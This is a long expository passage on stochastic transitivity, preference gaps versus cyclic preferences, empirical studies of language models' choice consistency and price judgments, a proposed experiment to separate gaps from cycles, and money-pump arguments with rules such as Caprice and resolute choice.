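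Regenwetter and colleagues tell a story about one person whose choices form the same cycle. A student named Jim meets his advisor three times a week and lets her choose between two meeting places. She picks the alumni center over the library on 20 of 30 occasions, the library over the coffee shop on 20 of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni center on 20 of 30. Jim doubts her rationality until she explains that she teaches in a different building each day and always picks the nearer place.

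Another student's advisor picks the alumni center over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni center over the coffee shop 70% of the time. His majority choices fit a ranking, so he passes the weak condition. But his triangle sum is 2.1, so he can't be choosing whichever place is nearer at the time. Someone who is nearer the alumni center than the library 90% of the time, and nearer the library than the coffee shop 90% of the time, must be nearer the alumni center than the coffee shop at least 80% of the time. A fixed ranking would explain his choices if he makes mistakes more often between the alumni center and the coffee shop than between the other pairs.

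An agent that fails the strong condition does not have one ranking with equal noise, but its preferences may still contain no cycles. The gap agent fails by more than the switcher does, so the size of the shortfall doesn't measure how close an agent is to having a cycle. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) notes that most models of random choice fail the strong condition and that many experiments have refuted it.

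Failing the triangle condition is better evidence of a cycle, though agents without cyclic preferences can fail it too. The undecided laptop shopper has rates of 1, 1 and 0.5, adding up to 2.5, but her strict preferences contain no cycle. A gap agent that settles its undecided pairs with a stored list can have rates of 1 on all three legs. A true cycler passes the triangle condition if it makes a mistake at least a third of the time on every leg.

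### How many repetitions are enough

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent's true rate of choosing one option in a pair is 0.5 or 0.6. With n independent offers, the standard error of the observed rate is about 0.5/√n. To reject an even split at the usual 5% level, she needs an observed rate at least 1.96 standard errors above 0.5. To have an 80% chance of seeing such a rate when the true rate is 0.6, she needs that cutoff to be 0.84 standard errors below 0.6. The difference of 0.1 must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors, so √n = 14 and n = 196.

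With only 20 offers, the evaluator would detect the difference about 13% of the time. Distinguishing 0.5 from 0.55 would take nearly 800 offers. A sweetening test also needs more offers, because she has to estimate the rate both before and after the improvement. To detect a change from 0.5 to 0.6, she needs about 400 offers of each version. For some language models she can avoid this work by reading the probability of each answer directly, as Wasson and colleagues did, but each reading covers only one wording and one order of the options.

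A gap agent's record can be misleading even after many repetitions, because its observed rates on the pairs with B will rarely be exactly one half. If it picks A over B more often than not, and B over A+ more often than not, the record contains a majority cycle, because it always picks A+ over A. This happens about 17% of the time with 20 offers of each pair, and the chance rises towards 25% as the number of offers grows. In another quarter of long records, B falls between A+ and A, and the rates pass all three conditions.

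Regenwetter and colleagues warn that when rates are near one half, artificial majority cycles are especially likely, and small-sample tests may reject the weak condition far too often. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* proposes a test that assumes the weak condition fails unless the data show that it holds. This guards against treating a lack of evidence against transitivity as evidence for it. But the test won't reliably clear a gap agent of intransitivity, because the agent's true rates count as a failure under that paper's "at least half" wording.

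### Tversky's gambles and their reanalysis

Tversky's 1969 study of cyclic choice is the best known. He screened 18 volunteers and kept eight who seemed prone to intransitive choices. Each of the eight chose 20 times between every pair of five gambles, with other gambles in between to make it harder to remember earlier answers. The gambles ranged from a 7-in-24 chance of the largest prize to an 11-in-24 chance of the smallest.

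Tversky thought some people ignored small differences in the chance of winning and took the larger prize, but paid attention to the chances when they differed more. This is like the rule that gave the laptop shopper a strict cycle. Tversky made participants choose between gambles and counted a gamble as preferred if someone picked it most of the time. Some people's majority choices formed cycles, and he concluded that individuals could have intransitive preferences.

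Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the results in 1985 and found that only one of Tversky's violations of the weak condition was statistically significant. In 2011, Regenwetter and colleagues applied the triangle condition. Six of the eight people violated it, but only one violation was statistically significant.

Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 people and no screening. They used an updated version of Tversky's gambles, a set with equal average winnings, and a set with prizes such as coffees and movie rentals. Two of the 54 data sets, both from the same person, significantly violated the triangle condition at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce two or three violations. They also simulated choosers with randomly selected choice rates that no mixture of rankings could produce, and their test detected about 77% of them.

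They also counted the circles of three in each person's choices, round by round, with one choice from every pair in each round. The two data sets with significant violations contained 29 and 46 circles, while some of the others contained as many as 55. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would average 50, because each of the ten possible triples would have a one-in-four chance of forming a circle in each of the 20 rounds. The highest counts therefore resemble arbitrary picking, which we would expect from people with gaps or ties.

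The dispute continues. Ranyard and Taylor's *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* reviews six replications of Tversky's task and reports that many individuals violate the weak condition in predictable ways. But people who switch between rankings can also violate it, so these violations alone don't establish cyclic preferences.

Response times may provide better evidence. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) start from the finding that people decide most slowly and make the most mistakes when two options seem close in value. A cycle that comes from mistakes should therefore include at least one slow choice. In the two data sets they examined, 54% and 90% of the violations of the weak condition involved only choices faster than the person's own median. They developed a stricter test and concluded that a substantial share of the violations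 reflected real cyclic preferences.

They argue against explanations that combine transitive preferences with noise. They assume that people have a preference or a tie between every two options, so they don't consider gaps. Someone who settles hard choices with a quick habit, such as always taking the larger prize, could also choose in cycles quickly and consistently.

### Gaps and switching that produce the same rates

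The switcher in the previous section has two rankings, one with B at the top and one with B at the bottom, and both put A+ above A. If it uses them equally often, its choice rates are the same as the gap agent's, so no condition on those rates can tell the switcher from the gap agent.

An agent that cycles only part of the time can produce the same choice rates. Suppose that half the time an agent prefers A to B, B to A+, and A+ to A, and the rest of the time it ranks A+ first, B second and A third. It always picks A+ over A and splits evenly on the other two pairs. Birnbaum uses mixtures like this to criticise Regenwetter and colleagues for relying on rates. In one of his examples, an agent follows a cycle about two thirds of the time and the reverse cycle otherwise. Its rates match those of the agent that switches between the rankings XYZ, YZX and ZXY, and they meet the triangle condition,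 even though none of its sets of answers is transitive.

Birnbaum's remedy is to look at which answers occur together. Suppose the evaluator asks about all three pairs in one session, and an agent with several preference patterns keeps to one throughout. The gap agent picks independently each time it is undecided. All three agents pick A+ over A, but differ in how they combine their answers about B.

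| Answers about B in one session | Gap agent | Switcher | Part-time cycler |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over both A and A+ | 25% | 50% | Never |
| Both A and A+ over B | 25% | 50% | Never |
| A+ over B, and B over A | 25% | Never | 50% |
| A over B, and B over A+ | 25% | Never | 50% |

After ten sessions, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that a gap agent has given only answers the switcher could give. Mistakes make the pattern harder to see, but the evaluator can estimate their rate by asking about each pair twice in every session. If an agent with a settled preference makes mistakes at rate e, it reverses itself with probability 2e(1 − e), so reversals on 18% of repeated pairs imply a mistake rate of 10%. A gap agent reverses itself half the time on the pairs that include B.

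Birnbaum also found signs that people's preferences persist for a while and then change. In the replication by Regenwetter and colleagues, 15 of the 18 participants gave more similar answers in rounds close together than in rounds far apart. One participant's choices among four of the five gambles formed a cycle in 12 of the 20 rounds. Someone who drew a fresh ranking for every choice would produce this cycle at most 32% of the time. Birnbaum considers the case uncertain, because the five gambles contain five sets of four, and one set could stand out by chance.

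Linked choices don't help tell the agents apart if the switcher draws a new ranking for every question. Its answers about B are independent of one another, like the gap agent's, so each combination of answers is as common from one agent as from the other. Charging a small price for each swap can still separate them, because the switcher will sometimes pay to swap between A+ and B and the gap agent won't.

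With a language model, the evaluator can treat one conversation as a session, but the model can then see its earlier answers. A model with a gap might pick B over A arbitrarily and then pick B over A+ to stay consistent, which would make it look like a switcher. Separate conversations avoid this, but a real switcher may then draw a new ranking in each one. The evaluator can still run the price test in separate conversations, because it doesn't require the ranking to stay the same between questions.

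## What the inconsistent choices of language models show

Researchers usually test language models by making them choose between pairs of options, with each choice in a separate conversation. As the previous section showed, an agent with gaps in its preferences and an agent that switches between rankings can produce the same choice rates. These experiments can rule out some explanations of a model's inconsistency, but to reveal a gap, researchers would also have to improve the options slightly or let the model decline to choose.

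### What a good fit to one utility function can hide

In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced an approach that later work followed. They fitted one noisy utility function to models' forced choices and treated decisive choices as a sign of complete preferences. A model with incomplete preferences could therefore look complete if it used a fixed habit to choose between options it does not rank.

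In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. The models chose between saving people of different religions or nationalities, saving animals of different species, and enacting different policies. For each model and subject, Zhou and Ackerman fitted a utility function to some of the pairs and used it to predict choices on another 5% they had set aside. Across the 28 fits, the predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and 88.9% of the time in the worst fit.

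This accuracy rules out arbitrary choice on most pairs, but some pairs could still be gaps. If the function predicts every firm preference correctly and does no better than chance where the model picks arbitrarily, 11% of the pairs could be gaps. But if the model settles its gaps with a stored ranking that agrees with its firm preferences, the function could predict every choice however many gaps there were.

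The choices could also contain some cycles. If the 5.6% of choices that went against the fitted ranking were scattered at random, about 5% of all sets of three options would form cycles, which is about 29,000 cycles with 150 options. But the reversals are more likely to be between close neighbours in the ranking, which would produce far fewer cycles, and Zhou and Ackerman report that the choices passed their transitivity checks.

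Many of the pairs were also easy. The options combined a group with a number saved. For every model, the three nationality outcomes with the highest utility saved 60 people each, and the three with the lowest saved one each. An agent that looked only at the number, and picked arbitrarily when the numbers were equal, would have no preference about nationality. Yet if ten different numbers appeared equally often, a utility function based on the number alone would predict about 95% of its choices. The utility functions fitted to the models' actual choices were least accurate for policies, which came without numbers.

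The numbers of people saved could have helped find gaps, because saving more people from the same country is a sweetening. Within each group, the fitted utilities rose almost perfectly with the number saved. An evaluator could look for two countries where a model reliably prefers saving more people within each country but stays unsettled between the two, as with the singing and law careers. Fitting a single utility function forces both countries onto one scale.

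Two other design choices made gaps in the models' preferences harder to see. Zhou and Ackerman set the models' temperature to zero, which makes a model give its most probable answer instead of sampling from the possible ones. A model then makes the same choice whether it leans 51% or 99% toward an option. They also recorded any answer they could not parse as half a vote for each option, so a refusal to choose counted as a tie.

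Zhou and Ackerman mainly wanted to know whether these preferences motivate the models. They asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and said that if its text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking. Three other models judged the texts without knowing which outcome each was written for. Excluding ties, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When Zhou and Ackerman urged a model to try hard, its text won 76.8% of the time against one written without the urging, so the models could have done better work.

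This means that a ranking measured with forced choices may not govern what a model does elsewhere, and a gap in that ranking may not carry over either. The models may still have had preferences in the behavioural sense.

### Moral choices tested one set at a time

Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations broke seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of the values behind people's moral judgements. One pair compared a boy who traps and kills stray cats with a professor who gives a student a bad grade out of dislike. Each principle appeared at six levels of severity and each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices per model and 60 in all.

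Wasson and colleagues read each model's choice probabilities directly and tested every set separately:

- 36 sets (60%) fitted a single ranking in the weak sense that the model gave the higher-ranked violation at least half the probability.
- 8 sets (13%) fitted a single ranking with at least 90% of the probability on the higher-ranked violation in every pair.
- 13 sets (22%) could have come from the random-ordering model.

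GPT-5.2 was the most orderly, passing the three tests on 10, 6 and 5 of its 12 sets. DeepSeek V3.2 passed the weak test on 9 sets and the 90% test on none.

A model with many gaps in its preferences might produce DeepSeek's results, but so would a model with many slight preferences. An evaluator could tell these apart by making one violation slightly milder and checking whether the probabilities change. The six severity levels don't provide this test, because both violations changed from one level to the next, and each level used new scenes. The severity ratings also came from people, and Wasson and colleagues did not check whether the models agreed with them.

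The prompt demanded a number, so the models had no approved way to decline. Gemini occasionally gave some probability to answers such as "Both" or "Neither", but never more than 0.074%. This shows that the model followed the instruction, which it could do with or without a preference.

Failing the random-ordering test is weaker evidence of cyclic preferences than it may seem. If a gap agent always picks A+ over A, and picks A over B and B over A+ half the time each, the three rates add up to 2, which is the limit of the triangle condition. If those two even splits become 51%, the total is 2.02 and the agent fails. Using exact probabilities removes sampling error but leaves almost no tolerance for such slight leanings.

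Passing a test can also be misleading. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order of the options changed either the model's ranking or its pattern of violations. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm fell from the worst violation to the second least bad, and most of the other principles also moved to the opposite end of the ranking. A preference for one position could cause such reversals. Suppose an evaluator keeps the seven principles in a fixed list and always puts the earlier one first. A model that always chooses the first option would reproduce the list as a perfect, decisive ranking, then reproduce it backwards if the evaluator reversed the options. It would pass all three tests both times without having any moral preferences.

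### How pooling can create a ranking

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's probabilities across its 12 sets. Four of the five models now passed both the weak test and the random-ordering test. Their rankings were almost identical, with physical harm first and disloyalty last, and resembled those of most people in an earlier study. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking from the averages did not match the ranking from any separate set. Gemini's averages passed the random-ordering test, although none of its 12 sets did.

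Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model always chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X in one set, and always does the reverse in another. Its choices form a cycle within each set, but they average to an even split on every pair, which a mixture of rankings can also produce.

Averaging can make choices fit the random-ordering model but can't stop them from fitting it. If each set could have come from a mixture of rankings, combining those mixtures gives a mixture that fits the average. The weak test has no such protection. Wasson and colleagues give an example with two sets that each follow a ranking:

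| | X over Y | Y over Z | X over Z | Majority choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | X, then Y, then Z |
| Second set | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.00 | Y, then Z, then X |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45 | A cycle |

Pooling choices across different option orders and wordings can hide a preference cycle or create one. Pooling the orders is the usual way to cancel out position bias, but an evaluator should test each order and wording separately before combining them.

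### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues studied seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models compared 50 items on each of four tasks. Two tasks were factual and asked which US city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. The others asked which joke was funnier and which person a runaway car should hit, using pedestrians from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. Each model saw every pair in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels.

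Chawla and colleagues measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity and compared the shortfall with what they would expect from a single ranking with equal noise. They rejected the single ranking in nearly all cases, and the result held when they kept the wording and order fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

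They then fitted a model with up to five rankings. For each comparison, the model draws one ranking and either makes a noisy choice based on it or picks between the two options with equal probability. The table gives the effective number of rankings, which is 1 if the model always draws the same ranking and 2 if it draws two rankings equally often. An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge properly.

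| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

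The numbers near five are the least certain, because five was the maximum and, in simulations, the method recovered five rankings less accurately than it recovered fewer.

Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts", whose members each have a coherent ranking. Human answers to the Moral Machine give this description some support. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, favored children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, favored doctors and executives. Those answers came from many people, so they would naturally contain several rankings. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembled the larger human component. Neither of Gemma 3 12B's two main components matched a human one or had a clear moral interpretation.

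The factual tasks make it harder to treat the components as values. Four of the seven models needed several rankings for city populations, and four needed several for half-lives. DeepSeek-R1 14B's largest component ranked Denver 41st of the 50 cities and two smaller ones ranked it third, though it is the 19th largest city in the country. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and attribute the components on the moral and joke tasks to plural values. But the fitting procedure is the same on all four tasks, so it can't show whether a second moral ranking reflects a second set of values or something like DeepSeek's error about Denver.

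Extra rankings also don't explain all of the inconsistency. In eight of the 28 cases, the effective number of rankings is 1.00, yet the same models failed the strong condition on those tasks. A single ranking with this kind of noise and coin tossing always satisfies the condition, so something else must have caused the failures, such as noise that differs between items, a few gaps, or cyclic preferences.

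A gap agent would look like a parliament with two members, and its effective number of rankings would be exactly 2, because its choice rates match those of a switcher that uses two rankings equally often. The coin tosses can't represent the gap, because each ranking has the same rate of coin tossing for all pairs, but a gap agent tosses a coin on some pairs and never on others.

The data may have contained more direct signs of gaps in preference. Chawla and colleagues note that language models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical cases, or say they are picking at random. The researchers discarded answers that named neither option and modelled the random picks as coin tosses. The people who originally rated the jokes could answer that neither was funnier, but the researchers dropped those answers too.

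### How the two studies can disagree

Chawla and colleagues conclude that a mixture of rankings often describes a model better than a single ranking does. Wasson and colleagues find little evidence of mixtures and report that a single ranking fits most often. These findings are compatible, partly because the two groups mean different things by "a single ranking".

Suppose a model has choice rates of 90%, 90% and 70%, like the second advisor in the previous section. It passes Wasson and colleagues' weak test but fails both the random-ordering test and Chawla and colleagues' test, which would require the last rate to be at least 90%.

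The two studies also hold mixtures of rankings to different standards. Chawla and colleagues held back some pairs and tested whether several rankings predicted them better than one. They often did, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives. Wasson and colleagues tested whether any mixture could reproduce a model's probabilities exactly. A mixture can predict better than a single ranking and still fail this stricter test. Every mixture that Chawla and colleagues could have fitted is a special case of the random-ordering model, so none could exactly match the probabilities in the 47 sets that failed it.

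Pooling answers across wordings and orders probably affects the results too. Chawla and colleagues held the wording and order fixed when they checked their rejection of a single ranking, but they fitted their mixture to answers from all eight combinations. In those pooled answers, a model with one ranking for each wording would appear to have several rankings. Wasson and colleagues found few mixtures in separate sets and many after pooling, as we would expect if some of the mixtures came from changes in presentation.

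The two groups also used different models and settings. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off and read the first token of the answer, while some of the models Chawla and colleagues tested reasoned before answering. Either group could settle part of the disagreement by applying both sets of tests to the same choices.

### Judges, prices and portfolios

Developers also use language models as judges to rank the answers of other models. Chawla and colleagues cite work by Xu and coauthors that found these judges' preferences to be intransitive, so the ranking depends on which model serves as the baseline. Incomplete preferences can cause the same dependence without any cycle. Suppose a judge always prefers A+ to A but has no settled preference between B and either of them. Then A+ wins more often than B does when A is the baseline, but A+ and A tie when B is the baseline.

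Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested models' judgments about prices instead of choices. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, read a description of someone's preferences about flights, apartments or hotels. In some questions they estimated the most this person would pay for an item, and in others how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it exactly as good as another. If the person would pay at most $300 for one flight and $380 for a second, and both have the same listed price, the second flight's price should have to rise by $80 to make the two equally good.

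The models' answers were often inconsistent. Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and looked for one dollar value per item that would explain the average answers. For five models, no such set of values explained the answers in any of the nine groups of questions tested. Qwen 3.6 27B failed the same test on four groups. The typical error was 2% to 6% of the listed price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. When they compared the two types of question, the answers differed significantly in 42% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. Most of these were differences in amount, and the two questions clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2% to 13% of cases.

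Gaps could produce this pattern. The woman with the job offer valued a day of vacation at somewhere between $1,000 and $4,000. At the lower rate, the long-vacation package is worth $40,000 less than the plain one, and at the higher rate, $20,000 more. If someone asked what change in the long-vacation salary would make the packages equal, she could answer anything from a $40,000 rise to a $20,000 cut. If she has to give one figure, she must pick from this range, and she might pick a different one if the question were worded differently.

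A complete ranking with a bias in one type of question would also explain the results, as it could for the beach clean-up programmes. An evaluator could separate these explanations by asking for the highest price at which the traveller would certainly switch and the lowest at which she certainly would not. If there is a gap, the two figures should be far apart. Even then, the gap might come from the description, because the models were answering for somebody else and a few sentences about a traveller may not settle how much she would pay for a better hotel.

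*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports much more orderly behaviour. Twelve models chose between investments that differed in expected return and risk, and their choices were transitive or nearly so. But moving an option to another position could change the value a model gave it, and adding a clearly inferior third investment could change how strongly it preferred one of the original two. The paper concludes that the order of the preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, and that the instability only becomes visible near indifference, which is also where gaps in preference would appear.

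Gradually changing return and risk is close to a sweetening test, and the models responded smoothly to these changes. If a model had a gap between a safe investment and a risky one, raising the return of one should, over some range, leave the choice rate unchanged. A choice rate that changes steadily as the return rises therefore counts against a wide gap. But the smoothness test alone can't exclude one, since a constant choice rate is also smooth.

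### Must a next-word predictor have intransitive preferences?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that systems that predict the next word must have intransitive preferences. If he is right, cycles are unavoidable in language models, and researchers need not look for another explanation for them.

We should expect some inconsistency because a language model computes new scores for every prompt. Nothing in the procedure ensures that X gets the same score when compared with Y as when compared with Z.

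The scores needn't disagree, because the procedure can produce any set of majority choices, including those of a perfect ranking. In six of its 12 moral sets, GPT-5.2 gave at least 90% of the probability on every pair to the choice its ranking required. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* also reports that a model fine-tuned (trained further) to have a chosen attitude to risk made choices that closely matched the target.

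A more modest version of the argument is plausible. Some of the prompts a model could receive will probably produce a cycle of choices. But the same is true of people, and it doesn't tell us whether any particular cycle comes from cyclic preferences, incomplete ones or the order of the options.

### Whether models recognise incomparable options

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models written lists of other agents' preferences, some of them incomplete, and asked, for example, whether an agent preferred one item to another. The lists gave enough information to answer only some of the questions.

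The models did much worse on the questions that had no answer. When neither of two bundles was better item by item, all four models almost always chose the bundle with the best single item, even if it contained only that item and the other bundle contained 20. They rarely mentioned that this was an assumption. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro also tended to invent a preference between single items that the list left unranked. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS 120B made the opposite mistake, often declaring items incomparable when a chain of stated preferences connected them.

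These experiments show that a model can settle comparisons with an undisclosed rule, as the agent with the stored list does. If a model's own preferences had gaps, such a rule would make its choices there look like firm preferences. The experiments don't show that the models have such gaps, because they concern preferences that the models read about.

Hosseini and colleagues also tried a multiple-choice format that included the answer "there is not enough information to decide". With this option, the models recognised more of the unanswerable questions. On questions about incomplete rankings, however, the option helped Gemini but led Claude to select it even when the question had an answer. An evaluator who lets a model defer should expect similar errors, and will need pairs for which she already knows whether the model ought to choose.

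### An experiment to separate gaps from cycles

An evaluator could start with two kinds of outcome that a model may find hard to compare, each in two sizes. For example:

- **A** restores 100 hectares of wetland, and **A+** restores 110.
- **B** preserves 100,000 pages of a historical archive, and **B+** preserves 110,000.

The evaluator would first make the model choose from each of the six pairs in separate conversations, using four wordings, both orders and 50 samples of each combination, for 400 choices per pair and 2,400 in total. If the model has gaps, it should reliably pick A+ over A and B+ over B but show no reliable preference in the other four pairs. As with the singing and law careers, this pattern would rule out both indifference in Thornley's sense and a single utility function with thresholds. She should examine the eight combinations of wording and order separately, because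 firm choices in opposite directions could produce an even split overall.

To look for cyclic preferences, she could add sets of circular choices that the model has already made, such as GPT-OSS 20B's choices among the athlete, the executive and the old woman. For each of the three pairs, she would slightly improve the rejected option and repeat the choice. If the model still rejected the improved option in at least two of the pairs, under every wording and in both orders, she would have good evidence of intransitive strict preferences.

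In the second stage, the model could also answer "either" or decline to choose. The evaluator would include pairs of identical outcomes, where "either" is the right answer, and pairs like A and A+, where the model should choose. If it declines to choose between A and A+, its refusals elsewhere are little evidence of a preference gap. A gap agent should choose between A and A+ but decline on pairs that mix wetlands with archives. A cycler should keep making choices that form a cycle.

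The third stage would separate gaps from switching. The evaluator tells the model that it is about to bring about one outcome and may exchange it for another at a small loss, such as one hectare or 1,000 pages. The earlier forced choices will have shown whether the model avoids such small losses. A gap agent should refuse to exchange A for B or B for A, whereas a switcher should sometimes accept each exchange.

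She should also try the procedure on models whose preferences she knows. She could fine-tune copies of a small model, each with one of four preference structures: a complete ranking, a ranking with gaps, two alternating rankings, or a strict cycle. She could then ask a colleague to identify which is which from the results alone. If the colleague couldn't, we could learn little from the same results on an unfamiliar model.

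A researcher needs to decide in advance how to interpret one possible result. A model might produce the same cycle every time she forces it to choose, but decline to choose in two of the three comparisons once she allows it. By the behavioural definition, its forced choices are a strict cycle, but its refusals suggest that it has gaps in its preferences and a stored rule for settling them. The forced choices are the better guide to what the model will do if it will always have to choose when people use it, while the refusals are the better guide if it will be free to keep what it has or ask for instructions.

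## Money pumps and the pressure to complete preferences

Whether an agent keeps the gaps in its preferences may depend on what it loses by having them. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with something worse than it could have kept. Philosophers use money pumps to argue against both cyclic and incomplete preferences. The argument against cyclic preferences is stronger, because they lead the agent to make the losing trades, while incomplete preferences only allow it to.

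### How a trader exploits a strict cycle

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson imagines a job candidate in 1955 who can choose a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up in rank brings more prestige for only slightly less money. But she prefers assistant to full, because the assistant professorship pays a lot more.

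She starts with the contract for the full professorship. She pays the dean $20 to swap it for the assistant professorship, another $20 to swap that for the associate professorship, and a third $20 to get the full professorship back. She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer. Her preferences haven't changed, so the dean can begin again.

If she knows about all three offers in advance, she can avoid the money pump by reasoning backwards. She would accept the last offer, so accepting the second would leave her $60 poorer with the full professorship. She prefers to stop at the assistant professorship, having paid $20 for a contract she likes better than her first.

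The dean can respond by changing the offers. *A Deluxe Money Pump* (Dougherty 2014) reports Wlodek Rabinowicz's result that someone with cyclic preferences who reasons backwards will make all three trades if the trader repeats any offer she refuses. Gustafsson objects that the result assumes she would still trust herself to choose rationally after making an irrational choice. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids this assumption with offers where every choice that backward reasoning recommends ends the trading.

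Gustafsson's version, the Upfront Money Pump, would go like this for the candidate:

1. The dean offers to settle on the full professorship immediately for $20.
2. If she refuses, he offers the associate professorship for nothing.
3. If she refuses again, he offers the assistant professorship for nothing.
4. If she refuses that too, she keeps the full professorship for nothing.

At the third step, she would take the assistant professorship over the full one. If she refused the associate professorship at the second step, she would end up with the assistant one, which she likes less, so she would accept. So if she refused to pay at the first step, she would end up with the associate professorship. She prefers the full professorship even at a cost of $20, so she pays for a contract she could have kept by refusing three times. Gustafsson shows that a longer series of offers could cost her over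 a million dollars, as long as adding a penny to every option wouldn't change her preferences.

This argument requires only the three strict preferences and a small enough price, so it applies to any agent with a strict cycle, including one whose preferences have gaps elsewhere.

### How a gap agent can lose

Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for gaps in 1997. We can illustrate it with the options from the previous section, where A+ restores 110 hectares of wetland, A restores 100, and B preserves 100,000 pages of an archive. An agent that holds A+ may swap it for B, because it has no preference between them. It may then swap B for A for the same reason, which leaves it with 10 fewer hectares than it started with and nothing in return.

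The agent didn't have to make either swap. If it tosses a coin at each offer, it will keep A+ half the time, stop at B a quarter of the time and end up with A a quarter of the time. The trader can't lead it back to the start as the dean did, because that would mean returning the 10 hectares. But he can keep reducing the wetland by offering B for A again and then 90 hectares for B. If the gap is local, the agent will stop swapping once it prefers the archive to the smaller wetland on offer, but it may never stop if the gap is global.

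Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* distinguishes two kinds of protection. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never require it to accept a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences permit it to. The gap agent in this example is unexploitable but not yet opportunistic.

The undecided laptop shopper from an earlier section is an intermediate case. She prefers the excellent laptop to the good one and the good one to the basic one, but can't decide between the excellent and the basic. If offered those two, she might take the basic laptop, then pay a cent to exchange it for the good one and another cent to exchange that for the excellent one. If she considers each offer separately, her preferences require her to accept both upgrades, but not to choose the basic laptop in the first place. If she knows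 the offers in advance, she can take the excellent laptop immediately or take the basic one and keep it.

### Rules that avoid the loss

A gap agent needs a rule for choosing when it has no preference. Under Mandler's rule, it keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative. This protects an agent that holds A+ from being traded down to A. But if the agent holds A and a trader offers B and then, if it accepts, A+, the agent refuses B and stays with A, although two swaps would have given it A+.

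Thornley proposes the Caprice rule, named after Brian Weatherson's rule for agents with several probability functions. The agent may swap options across a preferential gap, but it refuses any option worse than one it has already turned down. If it gives up A+ for B, it will refuse A. The agent also considers offers it can foresee. If it holds A and knows it could swap A for B and then B for A+, it makes at least the first swap.

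Another approach is resolute choice, which Edward McClennen introduced in 1990. The agent picks a plan at the start and carries it out, even if it later prefers to do something else. In *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, Jaffray (2013) interprets this as cooperation between a person's successive selves and proposes versions that prevent money pumps and are practical to compute.

The table applies each rule to the same offers. The last column concerns a cycler like the job candidate.

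| Rule | Holds A+; offered B, then A | Holds A; offered B, then A+ | Strict cycler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any swap except for something worse, one offer at a time | May end with A | May end with A, B or A+ | Pays at every trade |
| Keep what it has unless it prefers the alternative | Keeps A+ | Keeps A and misses A+ | Pays at every trade |
| Caprice rule, with foresight | Ends with A+ or B | Ends with A+ or B | Avoids the loss, but must sometimes refuse what it prefers |
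| Resolute choice | Ends with A+ or B | Ends with A+ or B | Avoids the loss, but must sometimes refuse what it prefers |

Memory and planning can therefore protect a cycler too, but she may have to choose an option she likes less. Suppose the job candidate adopts the Caprice rule in the Upfront Money Pump. She refuses to pay the $20, then refuses the associate professorship. At the last offer, only the assistant and full professorships remain, and she prefers the assistant one. But she likes it less than the associate professorship she just turned down, so the rule requires her to keep the full professorship.

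A resolute cycler also has trouble picking a plan, because for every outcome she could aim at, she likes another better. Gustafsson describes a rule that would exclude paying for the full professorship, since having it free is better and beats everything the paid version beats. The cycler could then plan to end with any of the three contracts, but in the dean's original series each plan makes her refuse a trade she wants. If she reconsiders before each trade, she may plan to stop at the associate professorship and then pay for the full professorship anyway.

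The Caprice rule never makes an agent with preferential gaps act against its preferences, provided the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what offers are coming and reasons backwards. Thornley proves this by contradiction, supposing that the agent has turned down X, that the rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X, and that the only alternative, Z, is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X, so everything still available is worse than X. An agent with foresight would not have turned X down. The proof doesn't work for an agent with cyclic preferences, because its strict preferences aren't transitive.

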